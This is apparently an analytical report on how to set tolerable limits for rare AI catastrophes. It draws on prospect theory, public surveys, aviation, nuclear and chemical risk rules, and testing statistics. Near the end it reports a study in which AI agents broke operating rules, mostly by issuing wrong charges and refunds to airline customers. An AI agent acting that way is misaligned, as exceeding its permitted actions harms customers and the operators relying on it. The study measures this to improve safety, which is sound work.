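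Tversky and Kahneman tested probabilities from 1 to 99 percent and claimed that their model fit reasonably well only between 5 and 95 percent. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A one-in-a-million risk is 10,000 times smaller than the smallest probability they tested.

Estimates of the weight people give to a one-in-a-million chance depend mostly on which formula is used to extrapolate. In 1998 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed another weighting function, exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α at 0.65, it stays within two percentage points of Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses from 5 to 95 percent, so an ordinary experiment would have trouble distinguishing them. But at one in a million, their curve gives a weight of about 1 in 14,000 and Prelec's gives about 1 in 250. A safety case that used either weight for a one-in-a-million catastrophe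 could be too high or too low by a factor of more than 50, even if the experiments were perfect.

The evidence for the basic pattern is much better. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated 17 of the questions from the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, adjusting the sums of money to local incomes. The results matched the original on 94 percent of the questions, and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts replicated. Most of the effects were smaller than in 1979, as one might expect when a famous result is retested on a larger sample. The participants were fairly young, and two-thirds had been to university, so they don't represent the world's population.

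Participants in the replication chose between losing 5 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. As in 1979, most preferred the certain loss. When the same amounts were gains, most preferred the gamble. This reversal appeared in only 63 percent of the countries, so it was one of the weaker results. One in a thousand was the lowest probability in the study, and all the money was hypothetical.

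Real money doesn't seem to change the pattern much. Tversky and Kahneman found little difference between people who received a flat fee and people whose pay depended on their choices, and they cite an experiment with several hundred participants that reached the same conclusion. But nobody can test real choices about disasters this way. The largest loss in the 1992 study was 400 dollars, so applying its results to a thousand deaths means extrapolating in severity as well as in probability.

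### Learning the odds from experience

People in these experiments were given the probabilities in writing. Drivers, doctors and engineers more often learn them from experience, and people who learn that way tend to underweight rare outcomes rather than overweight them.

In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read descriptions of two gambles with people who learned about them by trying them out. The second group saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, each of which produced a random outcome from one of the gambles when pressed. They could press both as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. In one problem the options were a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among people who read the descriptions, 36 percent chose the 10 percent chance of losing 32, compared with 72 percent of those who learned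 by pressing buttons.

Part of the reason is that people stop looking too soon. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times each. Someone who tries a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a bad outcome seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing that outcome. If they never see it, they have only seen one button lose 3 every time and the other lose nothing, so choosing the second is quite sensible on that evidence.

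Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined the results of many such studies in 2018, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between description and experience. A gap remained even in studies that almost eliminated sampling error, so people who had seen the rare outcome about as often as its odds implied still chose differently from people who had read the odds. The size of the gap depended on the kind of choice, and the signs that people weight probabilities differently after learning by experience came from choices between a risky option and a safe one. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces the same kind of choice.

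An engineer who has seen only failure-free test runs of an AI system is like someone who has pressed the button a few times and lost nothing. More testing may not correct the impression that the system is safe. A team that watched version A complete a year's 10 million tasks would still have a 99 percent chance of never seeing a severe failure. If A failed ten times as often as the developer believed, the chance would still be about 90 percent. The team would vividly remember a system that works, but could not tell from that experience whether its failure rate was tolerable.

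Reviewers usually learn about the same system from a document that states the probability of each failure, and people overweight small probabilities when they are presented this way. The engineers and the reviewers could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to deploy, because the engineers would worry less than the expected harm warrants and the reviewers would worry more. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on safety teams, and the experiments used probabilities of a few percent or more. If this prediction is right, developers shouldn't treat their engineers' confidence as additional evidence of safety, since the engineers would probably be about as confident in a system that failed ten times as often.

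### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

Most proposals for giving large accidents extra weight set the social cost of an accident that kills N people at N^α. With α equal to 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. With α at 1.2, it is about four times as bad, and with α at 2 it is 1,000 times as bad. Some safety regulators have adopted a similar rule, but that doesn't show whether the public wants one.

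Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no function of the number of deaths alone could adequately model an accident's impact on society. They concluded from several studies of how people judge accidents that public reaction depends heavily on what people infer from an accident about the future, which they called its signal value. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it made people think that reactors in general were more dangerous and cost the nuclear industry a great deal. A train crash with a well-understood cause may kill many people but change very little. They proposed that analysts model an accident's later consequences instead of raising the number of deaths to a power.

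Signal value matters a lot for AI because millions of copies of a model may share one flaw. A small accident that exposed a defect in version A would change the company's estimate of how often all the copies will fail. But this is not a reason to depart from expected utility. If an accident shows that more accidents are likely, or leads a country to abandon a useful technology, expected harm should include those consequences, and an exponent for large accidents would count some of them twice.

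Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) tried to separate the effect of the number of deaths from other differences between accidents. They asked people in Britain to compare safety on the London Underground with safety on the roads. An Underground accident can kill dozens of people at once, so people who dislike large accidents should value Underground safety more. Respondents wanted about 50 percent more spent on preventing each Underground death than each road death. They did so because passengers have no control over a train and depend entirely on the people who run it, not because of the size of the accidents.

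A similar premium could apply to AI, since bystanders have even less control over a model than passengers have over a train. If each death were valued at $15 million instead of $10 million, the break-even severity for A and B would fall from 111 deaths to about 74. But the premium would apply to every death an AI system caused, so it would not make a thousand deaths in one event worse than a thousand separate deaths.

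Officials may feel differently from the public. Hubert and colleagues (1991) questioned French decision-makers about major hazards and found that they gave extra weight to large accidents. Officials have reasons to do this that the public lacks, since a disaster can end careers and provoke an inquiry, while scattered deaths rarely do either. The extra weight could therefore reflect how bad officials think a disaster is for society or how bad it would be for them.

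Christoph Rheinberger found no such premium in 2010 when he asked members of the public and experts on hazards to evaluate prospects in which between 1 and 100 people might die. Neither group was averse to risk in the way that official guidelines assume. This is hard to reconcile with Hubert's result and with *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, in which a majority preferred one certain death to independent risks that might kill several people. However, the choices differed in form. Someone who picks one certain death over a gamble may be averse to uncertainty about how many will die, regardless of the size of the accidents.

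Overall, there is only weak evidence that people generally consider one large accident worse than several small ones with the same total deaths, at least when the large accident kills up to about a hundred people. Much of that evidence disappears once researchers separate the effect of size from the effects of control and signal value. We can learn little from these studies about an accident that kills a million people, which might overwhelm hospitals and governments in ways that respondents were not asked to consider.

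In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge human extinction. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and tested it on a total of 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was by far the greater, because extinction also destroys humanity's whole future. Only about a quarter of the participants in the basic version agreed.

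The share rose to about half when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they told them that humanity would otherwise go on to a utopian future. So the public doesn't have a settled view about how much worse extinction is than near-extinction, because people's answers depend on whether they have the future in mind. Anyone designing a policy survey has to decide how much to tell respondents about it. The participants were judging outcomes that were assumed to be certain, so these results bear on the severity of extinction but not on how to weigh a small chance of it.

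### What risk from AI would people accept?

Very few surveys ask people what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence did so in 2025, with 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, paraphrases the questions and reports these results:

- 94 percent expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
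- 80 percent would back holding advanced AI up for 10 years if that lowered the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.
- A majority support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1 percent catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The aviation result is the easiest to understand but probably the least useful, because an AI system has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million. Version A fails severely once in a billion tasks, which makes it about 33 times safer per task than a plane is per flight, but it still has a 1 percent chance of disaster every year. Respondents may have meant only that AI should be very safe.

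Noetel's claim that experts consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation has a related problem, because it assumes that a small chance of an enormous disaster is exactly as bad as the same expected number of deaths spread evenly over the years. He puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000, and he compares the risk to five crashes of a large airliner every day. Those crashes would be certain, whereas the forecasts he cites are for a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100. Many of the people he surveyed might think one is worse than the other, and it isn't obvious which.

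The two questions about trade-offs are more informative because they include a specific downside. At the death rate in Bostrom's timing model, a 10-year delay would give a living person a 22 percent chance of missing the benefits of advanced AI and reduce their chance of dying in a catastrophe by only 4.5 percentage points, so a person with Bostrom's assumptions should refuse it. Four in five Australians would accept it. Presumably most of them don't expect AI to let them live for 1,400 years, and the question as Noetel reports it didn't suggest that it would. Support for a 50-year delay is harder to explain by self-interest of any kind, since many adults alive today would die before it ended.

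The refusal of a 1 percent risk is even more striking. Even if "catastrophic" means that everyone dies, Bostrom's life-expectancy arithmetic implies that 20 extra years are worth any risk below 33 percent to someone with 40 years left. A person judging by life expectancy would have to treat a 1 percent chance as if it were 33 percent to refuse it.

Probability weighting can't explain that. Tversky and Kahneman's curve raises 1 percent to 4 percent, which makes the weighted loss 1.6 years. Counting losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains raises it to 3.6 years, still far below the 20 years offered. People who refused must have had other reasons, such as concern for their children or for humanity's survival, or an objection to gambling with other people's lives. They may also have doubted that AI companies would deliver the benefits or keep the risk to 1 percent. Only 23 percent of the respondents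 trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

These figures warrant some caution because respondents give up nothing by supporting a hypothetical delay, and it is easy to agree that a dangerous technology should be safer. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025, so the answers predate any events of 2026. Noetel cites them in an article that argues for specific regulation of AI. That doesn't make them wrong, but it would be a useful check if researchers with a different view ran a survey that also explained which medical treatments a 10-year delay might hold back.

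### Preferences or errors?

If people treat a 1 percent chance of loss as if it were 4 percent, a regulator could respect that as their preference or correct it as a mistake.

The argument for respecting the extra weight people give to small chances of disaster starts from consent. Cost-benefit analysis already bases the value of a statistical life on what people are willing to pay for safety, and it would be odd to accept their preferences about death while rejecting their preferences about risk. Departures from expected utility also seem to be more than arithmetic mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman gave a version of the Allais choices to 156 money managers, 53 percent violated expected utility's independence axiom. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky had students read arguments for and against that axiom, and most of those who had violated it stood by their choices. Fear is also a harm. If a 1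 percent chance of disaster makes millions of people anxious for years, removing that risk benefits them even if the disaster would never have happened.

The argument for correcting the weights is that they change when nothing important has changed. The 19-country replication includes a pair of questions that illustrate this. In the first, people receive 1,000 and choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, they receive 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second. A developer could presumably get either answer about a safeguard by describing it as a gain in safety or as a loss of performance.

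A regulator who adopted the weights for losses would also have to adopt the weights for gains, which are larger. At one in a million, the curve multiplies the chance of a loss by 72 and the chance of a gain by about 220. Loss aversion narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The psychology that makes people fear a rare catastrophe could therefore also make them accept real dangers for a tiny chance of a miraculous cure. A regulator who wants to use only the weights for losses needs a further argument for doing so.

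Using these weights can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator has the money for only one of two programmes, each aimed at a different disaster that would kill 1,000 people. The first eliminates a 0.5 percent risk, preventing 5 expected deaths. The second cuts a 2 percent risk to 1 percent, preventing 10. If the regulator applies the 1992 weights to each hazard separately, the first programme reduces the weighted risk by 2.5 percentage points and the second by about 2.3. The regulator therefore chooses the first, because the weights favour bringing a risk to zero. But the public is still not certain to be safe, since the other disaster can still happen.

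Separate weighting distorts the result even more in a safety case with many scenarios. In the earlier case, with 1,000 routes to the same catastrophe and a chance of one in 20,000 for each, a reviewer who weighted each route separately and added up the results would get about 108 percent, when the real risk is 5 percent. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory, like Quiggin's, avoids this by applying the weights to the combined probability of reaching each level of loss, which gives the 1,000 routes a total weight of 11 percent. Most people reading a list of dangers would not combine the probabilities first, so anyone who wants to use elicited weights should apply them to the total risk.

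In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to correct survey answers for probability weighting and loss aversion. They would use prospect theory to describe how people responded, remove the estimated effects of both biases, and put the remaining utilities into an ordinary expected utility calculation. The calculation would then use people's values for how bad each outcome is and the evidence for how likely it is. This seems the better approach for money and familiar risks, where experiments are good enough to estimate the size of the correction. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the correction would be little better than a guess, because two reasonable probability weighting curves differ by a factor of more than 50.

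Experts on AI don't agree about how much authority public preferences should have. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to respond to 98 statements. Some of these concerned the basis for a risk threshold, which is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. The options included people's preferences, expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. Participants generally agreed that thresholds need a justification and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone, but they reached no consensus on what the justification should be.

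The dispute over probability weighting may matter less for AI than it first appears. Correcting a weight of 4 percent back to 1 percent would make a large difference to the choice between versions A and B. It would hardly affect the choice of the Australians who refused a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, because even a weight of 4 percent is too small to explain their refusal. A regulator who wanted to overrule them would have to show that they were wrong about something else, such as the value of future generations or the honesty of the companies making the offer.

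## What limits do aviation, nuclear and chemical regulators set on rare disasters?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have had to set limits on disasters even though surveys have not settled how much risk of disaster the public would accept. They all require worse outcomes to be rarer, but they differ on how fast the permitted frequency should fall as the harm grows and on when cost should count.

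### One in a billion per flight-hour

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five classes by their effects:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10^-3 |
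| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

Each step up in severity from minor cuts the permitted rate by a factor of 100. The catastrophic class normally includes any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. This is the highest class, so a failure that would kill two people faces the same limit as one that would kill 500.

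The figure of one in a billion comes from the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should do better than that, with less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total directly would have meant analysing every hazard together, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

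10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A type of failure at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of happening in that fleet. If the model had 100 types of failure at the limit, together they would cause about nine accidents. A more complicated aircraft with 1,000 of them could still meet the limit for each type but have one accident per million hours, the rate the British officials had started from. The FAA accordingly says its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

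The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. If they can't show that failures are independent, they have to count them as one. By that standard, a safety case could not treat two copies of the same AI model as separate safeguards. The FAA also doesn't accept a calculated rate of 10^-9 as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

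### Limits on the risk to one person

British nuclear regulators start with the risk to an individual. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. A tolerable risk is one that people live with for some benefit, but expect someone to control and reduce further where possible. If they are content to leave a risk more or less as it is, it is acceptable.

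HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the same two limits for the public from 2020 guidance by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates British nuclear plants.

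The upper limit for the public is about equal to the average Briton's risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time HSE wrote its nuclear guidelines. The lower limit is about the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, constant exposure to a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million shortens an average life by one day, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 shortens it by 117 days. HSE says the upper limits rarely constrain industries, because most keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

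In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals relative to the other risks people face. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer. At the time, those increases were about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. The Commission's staff also use simpler stand-ins, such as a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. According to Koessler and colleagues, this indirect use of risk limits to work out what safety measures are adequate is unusual, and most industries compare the estimated risk with the limit directly.

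Limits on individual risk do not reflect how many people die at once. Suppose 10,000 people live around a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by it. That risk is the same whether the plant kills, on average, one resident every century or all 10,000 together once in a million years.

### F-N curves

HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there and, after some improvements, ministers judged it just tolerable.

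To apply such a limit to accidents of every size, analysts draw an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so a limit of the form

F = L / N^α

is a straight line with a slope of −α, where L is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. With a slope of −1, the line through HSE's point has an L of 0.01, because 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01.

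Suppose a chemical plant can have three kinds of accident. F for each size is the frequency of that accident plus the frequencies of all the deadlier ones:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency a year | F | Limit (0.01/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.002 |
| Fire | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.0002 |
| Gas cloud | 500 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

F is below the limit in every row, so the plant passes. If gas clouds were three times as frequent, it would fail.

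With a slope of −1, the line permits an accident with 100 deaths once every 10,000 years, or an accident with one death once every 100 years. Both average 0.01 deaths a year, so one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 100 accidents with one death each. The Dutch guideline for hazardous installations has a slope of −2 and an L of 0.001, and applies to accidents with 10 or more deaths. With that slope, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare, so one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each.

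| Deaths | HSE's point, extended with slope −1 | Dutch guideline, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The steeper slope of −2 is equivalent to making the social cost of an accident proportional to N^2, where N is the number of deaths. It gets little support from the weak evidence that the public cares about an accident's size for its own sake. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing a single death. A slope of −2 raises that to 7 billion francs per death in an accident that kills 1,000 people, so the whole accident counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs, when yearly world output is less than 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents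 instead, much as Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had proposed.

A reviewer who applied even the more lenient line would reject both versions of the AI agent, regardless of what they earn. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, their billion-dollar accident is equivalent to 100 deaths, which HSE's line permits once in 10,000 years. Version A's yearly chance of 1 percent is 100 times that limit, and version B's is 10 times.

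### When cost and benefit count

If a risk is above the upper limit, and so unacceptable, HSE would in principle rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The tolerable region lies between this limit and the broadly acceptable region. There, British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator can refuse a safety measure because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. According to Risktec, a consultancy, this test gradually loosens as the risk falls, and near the bottom of the region the cost only has to exceed the benefit.

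In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about 1 million pounds. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a new valve would halve that chance for 20 years. The valve would prevent 0.1 expected deaths, which is worth 100,000 pounds. The operator should pay up to that amount under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. ALARP requires the operator to pay more, though the law gives no fixed multiple. In its evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, so the operator would have to pay up to 200,000 pounds if the risk were low or 1 million if it were high.

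Under ALARP, the company should choose version B over version A. Switching from A to B costs 10 million dollars a year and prevents 9 million dollars of expected harm, so the cost exceeds the benefit but is not grossly disproportionate to it. With a factor of 10, the company should choose B whenever a severe failure would cost more than about 111 million dollars. This break-even cost is lower than under either Buchak's rule or Tversky and Kahneman's weights.

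However, gross disproportion applies the same factor to a valve that prevents a thousand scattered deaths and to one that prevents a single accident with a thousand deaths, unless the regulator raises the factor for large accidents. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, for sites with major chemical hazards, quotes advice that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that current policy is not to enforce reductions in risk solely because of the number who could die together. In practice, HSE's criterion for 50 deaths has worked more as a warning than as a ban. By 2009 HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it.

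### Are F-N limits incoherent?

A plant passes an F-N limit only if no point on its curve is above the line, so the result depends entirely on the worst point. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object that this can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions.

The unreasonable decisions arise because the rule ignores most of the curve. The expected number of deaths a year is F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 10,000 years touches HSE's line at one point and causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another plant might touch the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000. Its expected deaths are

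0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

a year. Høj uses this example to show that two plants can be equally tolerable under the rule when one is 7.5 times as deadly. If the accident at the safer plant happened once in 9,000 years instead of 10,000, the regulator would reject it and still approve the other.

The charge of inconsistency is more serious. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate it with a limit of F = 1/N and two systems. One has an accident every 10 years that kills 10 people, and the other has an accident every 100 years that kills 100. Each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses them together and adds their limits, the combined limit is 2/N. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then have a frequency of 0.11 a year against a limit of 0.2, and those with 100 or more deaths have a frequency of 0.01 against 0.02.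 The pair reaches at most 55 percent of its limit, although neither system has changed. Both could have accidents 80 percent more often and still pass together, though each would fail alone.

If the regulator instead keeps the limit at 1/N for the pair, two systems that pass separately fail when assessed together, so the result depends on what counts as one system. HSE's criterion covers a single site or one company's units in one location. If all 1,400 British sites were at the limit for 100 deaths, the country could expect such an accident about every seven years. Version A would have one every 100 years, so it looks far too dangerous compared with one chemical site but fairly safe compared with the whole industry. For a model that millions of people use, it isn't obvious which comparison is right.

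Evans and Verlander would replace the line with the decision-theory rule of minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. Averages add up, so if two systems each meet a limit on expected harm, the pair meets the sum of the two limits. A regulator who especially dislikes large accidents can still use this rule by making disutility rise faster than the number of deaths.

HSE concedes that the F-N method has drawbacks, but says that it has proved helpful "if used sensibly" and that its criteria are guidelines. It also objects more generally to relying on costs and benefits alone, because they set no upper bound on risk. Society may regard some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely. That is a reason to set some limit, but the limit could be on expected harm, which would avoid the inconsistency.

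A better defence of F-N curves is that they keep information that an average discards. A board that sees only "0.01 deaths a year" can't tell whether to plan for accidents that kill one person or ten thousand. The critique applies only to the limit line, so a safety case could plot the curve and still base its decision on expected disutility. A regulator could also keep the line as a trigger for closer review. An inconsistent result would then lead to some extra work but wouldn't decide whether a plant could operate.

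### Where the numbers came from

Regulators based most of these limits on risks that people already faced. The aviation figure came from the accident rate of the 1960s, HSE compared nuclear risk with mining and traffic, and the US nuclear goals are a fraction of everyday risk. This makes the limits easy to explain, but people may tolerate a risk because they have no choice, whereas miners are paid for theirs and drivers decide when to travel. HSE partly accounts for these differences in pay and choice by setting the limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers.

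Regulators have also copied one another. The FAA adopted the British aviation figures in 1982 and has kept them because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned to apply the same 10^-9 figure to electric air taxis carrying passengers over crowded areas. In Britain, an official committee extended the Canvey Island limit to the transport of dangerous goods. A regulator that copies a limit doesn't have to argue for a new one, but it can end up applying the limit where the original justification doesn't hold. HSE warns that its criterion for 50 deaths may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

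Cost-benefit analysis has influenced decisions about risks below the limits more than it has influenced the limits themselves. ALARP relies on it, and HSE took its value for preventing a death from the government's appraisals of new roads. HSE also describes a technology-based approach, which requires the best available safeguards regardless of cost, but rejects it as a universal rule because a furniture factory would then have to be as clean as a pharmaceutical plant.

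### Why the limits were workable

Engineers can trace how an aircraft or reactor might fail, part by part, and they have failure rates for many of the parts. In one HSE example, an assessor finds a reactor's emergency water supply too unreliable and demands a second one. The assessor then notices that one power cut could disable both, and requires one to run on electricity and the other on steam. Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. They argue that AI should do the same but that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees.

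Software was already a problem for this approach. In the 1992 revision of its nuclear guidelines, HSE said that the best anyone could justifiably claim for safety software was about one failure in 10,000 demands. It therefore insisted that a simpler, hardwired system back up the computers that shut down a reactor. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, and relies partly on checking how developers specified, built and verified it.

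Regulators also treat the numbers with some caution. HSE says it would be wrong to take a calculated one-in-a-million chance of a reactor failure literally, since some inputs are engineering judgement and the analysts may have overlooked something. Different models can give the same plant different levels of risk. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the Netherlands dealt with this by standardising its methods, because it considered comparable results more important than absolute accuracy. A plant that looks ten times as risky as another under the same method probably needs attention, even if both estimates are wrong.

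The size of the worst accident is also usually easier to estimate in these industries. An aircraft carries a known number of people, and a planner can count the homes around a chemical site. An AI accident may have no such ceiling. If extended to the deaths of all 8 billion people, HSE's line would permit extinction once in 800 billion years, and the Dutch line less than once in 10^22 years. Neither regulator designed its limit for such an event, and no analysis of an AI system could distinguish between those two rates.

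## How much evidence would show that a severe failure is rare enough?

An aircraft maker can estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the known failure rates of many parts. An AI developer has no comparable data for the parts of a model, so it learns how often the model fails mainly by testing it on tasks. These tests can show that a model is usually reliable, but they are a poor way to show that it fails severely less than once in a billion tasks.

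### What tests of agents report

Most agent tests report only a success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also measured how often agents break rules and how badly. The Princeton researchers tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. Each model attempted every task five times.

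Two of the study's twelve metrics concern safety. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as checking a customer's identity. The harm metric covers only the tasks with a violation and gives the worst violation in each a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The researchers combine the two:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

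The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years covered. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and few violations were highly severe.

That overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves safety out. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent might behave safely 99 percent of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1 percent, and an average would hide the catastrophes. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so more consistent behaviour can't make up for worse violations.

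This is a sensible rule, but the safety score can also hide a catastrophe. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a minor mistake in 4 percent of tasks, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. The sample is also small, with only 130 runs per model. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the rest contained errors, and ran each model five times on each task. Another AI model judged whether a violation had occurred.

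### The rule of three

Suppose a model completes n independent tasks without a severe failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

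p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tasks, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 130 clean runs, the limit is 2.3 percent. The company with versions A and B, which does 10 million tasks a year, would need far more:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 million (deploying beats not deploying) | 60 million | 6 |
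| Below 1 in 10^9 (version A's estimated rate) | 3 billion | 300 |
| Below 1 in 10^10 (version B's estimated rate) | 30 billion | 3,000 |

One severe failure during testing would raise the number of tasks required from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion. The developer would also have to restart the count whenever it changed the model, unless it could show that the change made no difference. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem with miles instead of tasks.

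A very large service could collect 3 billion tasks in three days, but at that volume it would also need a much lower failure rate than version A needs. A period without severe failures shows only that the developer should expect fewer than three over the next period of the same length. Even if version A has no severe failures in its first year, the expected number of billion-dollar accidents in its second year could be almost three.

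Running the tests in a simulation before release avoids real accidents, if the simulation is secure. But even at 10 cents a task, 3 billion tasks would cost 300 million dollars, which is 30 times the extra money A earns in a year compared with B.

### What software engineers concluded

Computer scientists faced the same problem when aircraft began to depend on software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that it was usually impossible to demonstrate the reliability that regulators were asking for. Their immediate prompt was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in 10^9 hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation on a single system.

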